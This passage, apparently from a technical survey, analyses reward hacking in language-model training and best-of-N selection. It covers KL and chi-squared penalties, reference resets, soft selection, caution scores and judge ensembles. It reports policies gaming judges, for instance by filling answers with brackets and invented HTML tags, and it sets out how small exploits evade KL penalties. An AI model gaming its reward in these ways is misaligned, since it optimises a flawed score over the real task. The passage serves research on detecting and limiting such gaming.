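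Liu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their small language-model judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These judges had been fine-tuned on about 164,000 examples to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, given by the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues then used them in GRPO, with new prompts and up to 1,200 training steps, and had the gold judge score the trained policies on 1,000 further prompts.

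For the KL test, they chose their largest judge without a reasoning step, which had 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Before policy training, this judge agreed closely with the gold judge (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Gaming occurred in every run. (Their judges that reason before scoring led to a different kind of failure, which a KL penalty was not used to address.)

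This result comes from one judge and one policy, and the researchers tried no penalty weight above 0.1. A large enough weight must stop gaming because it keeps the policy at the reference model, but it also stops the policy from improving.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result for models that earn points within a system of rules. A KL penalty only marginally changed how these models searched for loopholes.

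A moderate penalty may fail because an exploit can require far less KL divergence than useful changes do. Small changes of wording add up over a long answer, so an average log ratio of 0.05 per token comes to 25 nats over 500 tokens. In the summarisation runs by Ono and colleagues, the gold score of a policy trained with ordinary GRPO peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats. But if 1% of the reference model's answers use an exploit, a policy can come to use it in every answer with a divergence of only 4.61 nats. A penalty weak enough to allow 100 nats of useful change will do little to prevent a change of less than 5. Gao and colleagues make the more general point that a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

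### Experiments in which a penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues also trained their maths policies with a language-model judge instead of the rule that checks correctness. They gave the judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the correct answer, and it scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the policies' accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
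|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The researchers saw policies fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which confused the judge. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose well above its starting level. The results for the larger policy come from single runs, but a difference of more than 50 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

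These results are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the settings differ in how far exploits outscore honest answers. A judge that sees the correct answer can give a correct solution the top score, so the policy has little to gain from brackets and tags. Even a small penalty may then favour ordinary solutions, as with the exploit that scores 0.61 in the simple example. In open-ended tasks, a judge may rate an exploit well above any honest answer the policy can write.

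A KL penalty also did more than early stopping alone in one comparison. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to follow general instructions, using early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, judged the answers against reference answers. With its weight tuned for each model size, the penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. This conflicts with the earlier finding that a penalty merely stops the policy sooner on the same curve.

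The penalty's weight can also be too small to prevent gaming. On the summarisation task, Ono and colleagues found that the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001, even with their own defence added. That defence gives less weight to an answer if a slight change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. Raising β to 0.01 was far from enough on its own. A policy with 1 billion parameters then won 21.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries after ordinary GRPO and 60.0% with the added defence.

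### Changing the anchor or the gradient

A fixed reference model eventually limits how much the policy can improve, so some developers replace it during training. In a reference reset, the current policy becomes the new reference model, and the KL divergence returns to zero.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum each time, every round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor of exp(s/β), so five rounds give the same result as one round with β divided by five. In the simple example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would produce the policy in the bottom row of the first table, where 49% of answers are exploits.

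In practice, resets did better than this predicts. Ackermann and colleagues used them on the summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched that. Two of the three other policies also improved clearly, and the last stayed about the same.

The researchers base their explanation on the gradient, which is the direction and size of the update that would raise the reward fastest. Late in each round, the policy reached a region where the gradient was small, meaning that slight changes to the policy's weights hardly affected the score. The reward model was also more accurate there. They argue that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot.

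Gradient regularisation applies this idea directly by penalising the size of the gradient instead of the distance from the reference model. It gave the best results in the maths table above. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose between separate tokens. The method could also fail if a judge overrates a broad region of similar answers, because the gradient would not reveal the error. The researchers did not encounter such a judge.

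### Judges with extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty can guarantee a good result. They model the judge's score as the true value plus an error, and find that the guarantee depends on how often the reference model's outputs have extremely large errors.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a high value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise it has a light tail, as the normal distribution does. Wealth and earthquake damage are often described as heavy-tailed, because a few cases are much larger than the rest.

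If the judge's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can provably achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

1. Choose a high score t. The reference model's answers exceed it with some tiny probability q.
2. Raise the total probability of those answers to c/t, where c is a fixed number, and lower the probability of all other answers slightly to make room.
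3. Each of the favoured answers scores more than t, so the average score rises by about (c/t) · t = c or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore shrinks towards zero, while the gain in score remains at least c.

For example, with c = 1, each change below raises the average score by about 1 or more. The chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

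| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the judge's error has a heavy tail, the way to raise the score that diverges least from the reference model is to produce an extremely overrated answer very occasionally. The policy is then almost identical to the reference model. If the answers' true value has a light tail, the policy can be hardly any better than the reference model, even though the judge's average score for it may be enormous.

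Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can bring real improvement. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. So were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens, but the larger model's scores for such strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search could not cover all possible strings, but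 it found nothing like the exploits in the proof, which reach extreme scores with little divergence.

Many judges give scores within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 for a rubric or 0 to 9 for a rating, so their scores cannot have heavy tails. This rules out the construction above, but the judges can still be gamed, as the simple example shows with scores that never exceed 1.

The positive result does not hold because real errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a simple case where the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores mostly go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because these are more common than answers that deserve such scores. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why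 the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments, although the reward models in their own study appeared to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training with reward models.

### Penalties that grow faster for rare answers

A KL penalty uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows slowly. In the simple example, the penalty for always giving the exploit is less than seven times the penalty for always giving the good answer, although the probability ratio is 100 instead of 2.

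The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 )²

It equals 0.5 for always giving the good answer and 49.5 for always giving the exploit, which is 99 times as much. With this divergence in place of KL, the optimal ratio for each answer is

π\*(y) / π_ref(y) = 1 + ( s(y) − λ ) / β

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

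| β | Exploit's share, KL | True value, KL | Exploit's share, chi-squared | True value, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.507 | 2.0% | 0.511 |
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 0.493 | 3.5% | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.294 | 5.9% | 0.565 |

The two penalties differ in strength at the same β, so comparing the best value in each column matters more than comparing values within a row. With the best β for each, the chi-squared penalty reaches 0.566 and the KL penalty 0.508.

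Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive general limits for a mixture of the two penalties. If scores range from 0 to R, training with the mixture can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 with the mixture and 22,026 with KL alone.

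Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which a KL penalty fails at every β. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time and two other answers very rarely. One of the rare answers is excellent and the other is worthless, but the preference data happens to contain neither, so the reward model may confuse them. With a small β, the KL-penalised policy puts most of its probability on the worthless answer. With a large β, it stays too close to the reference model, which often gives poor answers. The chi-squared penalty allows a β small enough to favour the decent answer without putting most of the probability on the worthless one. They use this penalty in a method that trains directly on preference pairs and needs only a one-line change to the usual loss.

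Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that also covers reinforcement learning. It uses the correlation r between the judge's score and the true value on the reference model's answers. With each improvement measured in standard deviations of the corresponding score, and with a chi-squared divergence defined without the factor ½,

improvement in true value ≥ (1/r) · [ improvement in judge's score − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

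In the simple example, r is only 0.60, even though the judge gives 99% of answers exactly the right score. For the chi-squared policy at β = 0.2, the formula guarantees that the average true value rises by at least 0.021, and the actual rise is 0.037. To use the guarantee on a real task, developers need to estimate r, which requires gold scores for a sample of the reference model's answers.

The chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model. They used a larger reward model to compute the gold score, and reported the median of five runs with the best weight for each penalty. The gold score was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation among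 the KL runs. The chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results from run to run, and in their experiments overall it was less sensitive to the choice of weight.

Penalising rare answers more heavily also suppresses some excellent ones. A policy that solves a difficult problem once in a hundred attempts has to make that solution many times more likely. In the simple example, an answer with an initial probability of 1% and a score of 1.0 would reach only 5.9% at β = 0.1, even if it fully deserved that score.

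For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring distance by the situations an agent reaches rather than by its individual decisions. A small change in each decision can gradually lead an agent into situations that the reference policy would almost never reach. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in the situations reached improved considerably on the reference policy, while penalising changes in decisions did not improve on it. The two measures are equivalent when a model gives a single answer to a prompt.

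### Reasons to keep a penalty

Without a penalty, nothing in the objective stops an exploit from spreading to almost every answer. Adding a penalty creates a point at which training should settle. In the simple example at β = 0.2, the exploit levels off at 9.8%, and the average true value falls by only 0.003. The damage may be larger with a real judge, but limiting it is still useful when developers do not know which exploits exist.

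A penalty also gives anyone monitoring the training more time to notice gaming. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in the 2022 experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a policy trained for twice as long was about four times as far from the reference model. If a penalty slows this movement, a gold judge run every 20 steps will score more checkpoints between the first signs of gaming and a collapse.

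Developers who leave out the penalty can still calculate and record the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy's size hardly affected the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The peak from an earlier run may therefore indicate when to start checking the next run more often, provided that the judge and the training method have not changed.

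## Selecting the best of N answers without over-selecting

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because the answer has only N chances to appear. With four samples, the exploit in the simple example, which starts at 1%, can reach at most 4% of the delivered answers, whereas training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raised it to 49%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. The formula is accurate as long as the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the N samples. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

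In the simple example, the average true value with N samples is

0.6 · 0.99^N − 0.2 · 0.49^N

The first term is the value of a good answer times the chance that no sample is an exploit. The second term subtracts the difference in value between a good and a weak answer, times the chance that every sample is weak.

| N | Upper limit on KL (nats) | KL in the example (nats) | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
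|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 3.9% | 0.565 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.85 | 14.9% | 0.511 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.86 | 47.4% | 0.315 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.04 | 92.4% | 0.046 |

Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the judge's scores, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for N = 4, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64, so extra samples soon add little.

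### When selection is safer than training

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy's weights, so developers who notice gaming can lower N immediately. If training has produced a policy that games the judge, they have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Selection is also less likely than training to find rare exploits. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, every selected answer comes from the original model, so the chance of finding an exploit depends on its probability under that model and the number of draws. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would appear among 16 samples for about one prompt in 62,500. A training run may draw millions of answers, and once it has reinforced an exploit, the policy produces it more often.

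These advantages disappear if developers train the policy on the selected answers, as Beirami and colleagues say the developers of Llama 2 did. If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of selected answers exactly, five rounds of best-of-4 would have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,024, and nearly every answer in the example would be an exploit.

Selection offers little protection against exploits that the original model already produces often. If they made up 10% of answers and the judge always preferred them, best-of-16 would choose one 81% of the time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the typical pattern of gaming with best-of-16 on programming problems, without any training and with judges from several model families. Whether a judge overrated or underrated the selected programs depended on whether its prompt asked for strict or lenient marking.

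### Why more samples sometimes keep helping

This decline does not always occur. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), selection by a language-model judge improved answers to open-ended questions by 7.8 points at N = 4 and by 17.2 points at N = 40. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, so it may have shared some of that judge's mistakes.

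*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the difference by comparing the highest scores that right and wrong answers receive. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Right answers then make up 64% of those scoring above 2, half of those above 3 and only 7% of those above 5. Selection therefore favours right answers when N is small but wrong ones when N is large, even though wrong answers have a lower average score.

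The same work derives a warning signal from the judge's scores alone, which developers could use to decide when to stop sampling. The signal relies on the scores of right and wrong answers forming separate groups, so it may fail when wrong answers score higher on average.

If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, extra samples can't produce this reversal. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of best-of-N with such a judge. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right:

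ceiling = p(1 − ρ⁻) / [ p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺ ]

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that are right, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. With p = 30%, ρ⁺ = 20% and ρ⁻ = 10%, accuracy is 58% at N = 4 and levels off at 66% as N grows. Cutting the false-positive rate to 5% would raise that limit to 89%, while eliminating all wrong rejections would raise it only to 68%.

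### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks one of the N answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. The probability of picking an answer with score s is proportional to exp(λs), where 1/λ is the temperature. At λ = 0 all N answers are equally likely, and as λ increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the distribution of selected answers approaches the optimal KL-penalised policy as N grows, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The corresponding penalty weight is β = 1/λ. Developers can therefore try different penalty weights without training a policy for each one.

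Like the KL penalty, soft best-of-N is weakened by its sensitivity to the size of the exploit's lead. In the example, the best λ for N = 64 is about 3, which raises the average true value from 0.315 to 0.509. This avoids the collapse, but because of that sensitivity the result is still worse than ordinary best-of-N with four samples.

Converting scores to percentiles reduces this problem because the exploit's lead over good answers then depends only on rank. If the answers in the example all had slightly different scores, and therefore different percentiles, soft selection from many samples could reach 0.556.

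Khalaf and colleagues use percentiles in HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing N or λ. Developers score a set of answers once with both the judge and a gold measure. HedgeTune then looks for the λ at which the judge's percentiles and the gold scores have zero covariance among the selected answers. Putting more weight on the judge's score improves the selection below that λ, where higher-scoring answers are still better on average, and worsens it above that λ.

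Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, for methods including ordinary best-of-N, the average true value has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, which makes the best setting easier to find. The turning point can be a low point instead of a peak, with true value falling before it rises.

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt and reversed the relation between judge and gold scores among the 5% of answers that the judge scored highest. With a tuned λ, soft selection scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Further tests used small reward models trained on preference labels, some of which were deliberately wrong. Where ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined, tuned soft selection reached the same peak and stayed there. Where the judge's scores ran against the gold scores throughout, the best choice was λ =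 0, which ignores the judge.

A λ tuned for one judge may not suit a judge with different errors. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N to choose actions for a simulated robot and added errors to the simulator that scored the actions. With noisy object positions, best-of-N selected 95 unsafe actions as safe at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. Soft selection at N = 75 raised the rate of safe task completion by about 4 percentage points for two kinds of error and by 1 point for the third. The best λ differed between kinds of error.

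Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random for each prompt and picks the highest-scoring answer. Its only setting is the average number of samples. It closely approximates the KL-penalised optimum for percentile scores. In the example, an average of about 5.3 samples gives a true value of 0.558.

### Penalising unlikely or unusual answers

Another approach subtracts a penalty from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced this for best-of-N. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues analyse two versions in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025).

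In the KL version, the penalty is the divergence of a policy that always gives the answer in question. The rule therefore selects the answer with the highest value of

s(y) + β log π_ref(y)

In the example, any β above 0.103 makes a good answer score higher than an exploit. At N = 16, the samples almost always include a good answer, so the average true value reaches 0.6. KL-penalised training leaves some probability on exploits at any β, whereas this rule always picks the answer with the highest score after the penalty.

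Real answers are harder to separate this way because log probabilities add up over tokens, so a long, careful answer may look far less likely than a short, empty one.

The Wasserstein version needs no probabilities. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts β times the answer's average distance from all N samples from its score. This favours answers that resemble the others, so it can remove a lone exploit but not one that appears in many of the samples. The number of comparisons grows with N², so the method takes a lot of computation when N is large.

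Ichihara and colleagues also developed versions that sample an answer from an optimised distribution. They show that the KL version maximises the score under the worst error in a set. This set allows larger errors on answers the reference model rarely gives, and it grows as β increases. The guarantee does not directly cover the simpler rules that always select the top answer.

In tests on two datasets of general instructions and conversations, a penalty based only on length matched or outperformed the more complex methods. Length may have accounted for much of the judges' error on these datasets.

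### Chi-squared selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examine how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, and let C measure how rarely the reference model gives the answers that the ideal policy prefers. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

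C/N + √N · ε

More samples reduce the first term because good answers become easier to find. They increase the second because the judge has more chances to make a large mistake. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule keeps it on the order of ε. In the simple example, where ε is 0.1, these quantities are 0.22 and 0.1.

Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty from the previous section at the time of selection.

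1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (s − λ)/β) over the samples is 1. This quantity is an answer's weight.
3. Go through the answers in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted answer.

For β = 0.1 in the example, λ is about 0.41. The rule accepts every exploit it reaches, 32% of good answers and no weak ones. However many samples are available, the average true value is close to the 0.565 obtained by training with the chi-squared penalty at this β.

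Huang and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible order of error, given the right β, and that the guarantee does not worsen as N increases. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/β, but would grow exponentially with 1/β in a similar procedure for a KL penalty.

They tested it with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer, first for best-of-N and then for chi-squared selection.

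| Reward model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | MMLU maths and chemistry | Advanced maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Chi-squared selection prevented the clear loss with the weakest judge on grade-school maths. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours chi-squared selection, because the researchers tuned its β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen N was mostly either more accurate than chi-squared selection or needed fewer samples.

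### Caution about unfamiliar answers

Chi-squared selection limits departures from the reference model regardless of what makes an answer unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this is too conservative and instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the judge.

They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. This requires prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels. The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones. For each of the N answers, they then calculate

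cautious score = judge's score − λ · (prediction error)²

and select the highest. The extra computation per answer is similar to that of scoring it with the judge.

Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and OASST as the judge, with N up to 512. They trained the predictor only on grade-school maths. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

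| Test | Judge alone | Judge with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On grade-school maths, using the judge's score cautiously raised the peak and reduced the later decline from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5. On the two harder tests, even cautious use of the score made selection worse, and the best method was to ignore it and select the most familiar answer.

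The weight on caution, λ, mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test on grade-school maths, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without caution, 76.0% at λ = 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Making the predictor more powerful did not help, because the stronger predictor also learned to reproduce the activations for unusual answers. Predicting the outputs of a random network, an older technique for detecting novelty, gave at most 74.9% accuracy.

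Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a long, wrong solution that the judge ranked first of 1,000 and the cautious score ranked 996th. This solution also lacked the required answer format, which the cautious score's preferred solution followed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for the usual format. An exploit that looks like an ordinary solution would receive little penalty.

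### Choosing at random from the top answers

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They argue that when people or models can only pick the better of two answers, the natural measure of success is how often the selected answer wins such comparisons, not its average value. They also measure the judge's error by comparisons, as the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it ranks wrongly, with ties counting half. This error is about 2% in the simple example.

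Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is provably as good as any selection rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are consistent because a win rate ignores the size of a loss, so a worthless or dangerous answer counts the same as one that narrowly loses. For tasks where rare, very bad answers matter most, the average-value analysis is more relevant.

Best-of-N still gets worse under the win-rate measure if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose sampling N answers, keeping the top ⌈N/M⌉ by the judge's score and returning one of these at random. With N = 64 and M = 2, the answer is drawn from the top 32. No answer's probability can rise by much more than a factor of M, however large N is, and the guarantee does not worsen with more samples.

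In the example with M = 2, the average true value is 0.570 at N = 16, 0.580 at N = 64 and 0.585 at N = 256. The top half of a large sample contains few weak answers, and exploits make up only 2% of it. M = 2 works this well because half of the original answers are good. If only 5% were good, the top half would be mostly weak answers, and developers would need a larger M, which would let more exploits through.

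The rule also uses many samples for a small gain. With 64 samples, it improves on ordinary best-of-4 by only 0.015. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers can tune N.

### Testing whether a judge can choose

All these rules need a judge that can rank answers to the same prompt. A judge may agree well with gold scores across a dataset and still rank those answers badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after he subtracted each prompt's average.

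Some prompts receive better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Recognising these differences raises a judge's overall agreement with the reference scores, but doesn't help it choose among answers to one prompt.

Landesberg measures the usefulness of selection by its recovery rate:

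recovery = (value of judge's choice − value of random choice) / (value of best choice − value of random choice)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. He then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
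| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of test answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the 5,000-prompt test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. He recommends testing on answers as similar as those the judge will choose between. Most of his candidates came from different models or prompts. In a pilot with 24 prompts and several answers from one model, recovery was only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70.

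Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers, which compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

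## Combining judges: aggregation rules and shared errors

The selection rules in the previous section use a single judge's scores. An ensemble instead has several judges score each answer and combines their scores into one reward, for training or for best-of-N. This helps when the judges make different mistakes, because an answer that one judge overrates gets lower scores from the others, but it can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

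### Aggregation rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define three rules. With s₁ to s_J for the scores that J judges give an answer, the combined reward is

mean: (s₁ + … + s_J) / J

minimum: the lowest of the J scores

variance-penalised mean: mean − λ · (variance of the J scores)

Coste and colleagues point out that one judge overrating an answer can raise the mean score enough for the policy to exploit it. Using the minimum score prevents this if at least one judge does not overrate the answer, but it can be too cautious. The variance penalty lowers the reward when the judges disagree, and developers have to choose its weight λ.

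Judges that only accept or reject answers can vote. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, with independent errors. A majority vote accepts 10.4% of wrong answers and rejects 2.8% of right ones. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an answer reduces the share of wrong answers accepted to 0.8%, but rejects 27.1% of right ones. If accepted answers receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, right answers average 0.70 more than wrong ones with one judge, 0.87 more with the majority vote and 0.72 more with the unanimous vote. If the judges all made the same errors, either vote would give the same results as a single judge.

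Developers can also average the weights of several reward models, provided the models have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained model. The result is a single judge that takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. But it gives only one score, so developers can't take a minimum or penalise disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that earlier work on weight averaging covered only reward models with shared pretraining, and they found that such models make especially similar errors.

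### Two judges and one exploit

Suppose we add a second judge, B, to the original judge A in the simple example. B agrees with A about good and weak answers but scores the exploit 0.2 instead of 1.0. The table shows the average true value after best-of-16, with ties broken at random, and after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

| Rule | Exploit's combined score | True value, best-of-16 | True value, KL penalty |
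|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A alone | 1.0 | 0.511 | 0.294 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Any of these rules, if B also scores the exploit 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.511 | 0.294 |

The mean only just works here, because it gives the exploit the same score as the good answer. If B scored the exploit 0.3, the mean would be 0.65, and best-of-N would pick the exploit as often as with A alone. If two of three judges score the exploit 1.0, the mean is at least 0.67 even if the third scores it 0, whereas the minimum works if just one judge is right.

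However, the minimum lets one judge's harsh mistake decide the result. If B scored the good answer 0.3 by mistake, the minimum would rank it below the weak answer's 0.4. The good answer's mean would be 0.45, which would still put it ahead.

### Putting scores on one scale

These comparisons assume that a score means the same thing from every judge. Reward models do not guarantee this, because each can add its own arbitrary constant to all of a prompt's scores.

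Suppose A scores the good answer, the weak answer and the exploit 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, while B scores them 10.6, 10.4 and 10.2. The minimum is always A's score, so the exploit wins even though B ranks it last. The constant 10 in B's scores does not affect how the mean ranks the answers, because it raises all their means equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

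( R(q, a⁺) + R(q, a⁻) )²

The correction pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. Judges trained on ratings of single answers don't need it.

If one judge scores from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, their mean mostly follows the first. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore subtracts each judge's average score and divides by that judge's standard deviation, estimating both on a separate set of answers. This does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

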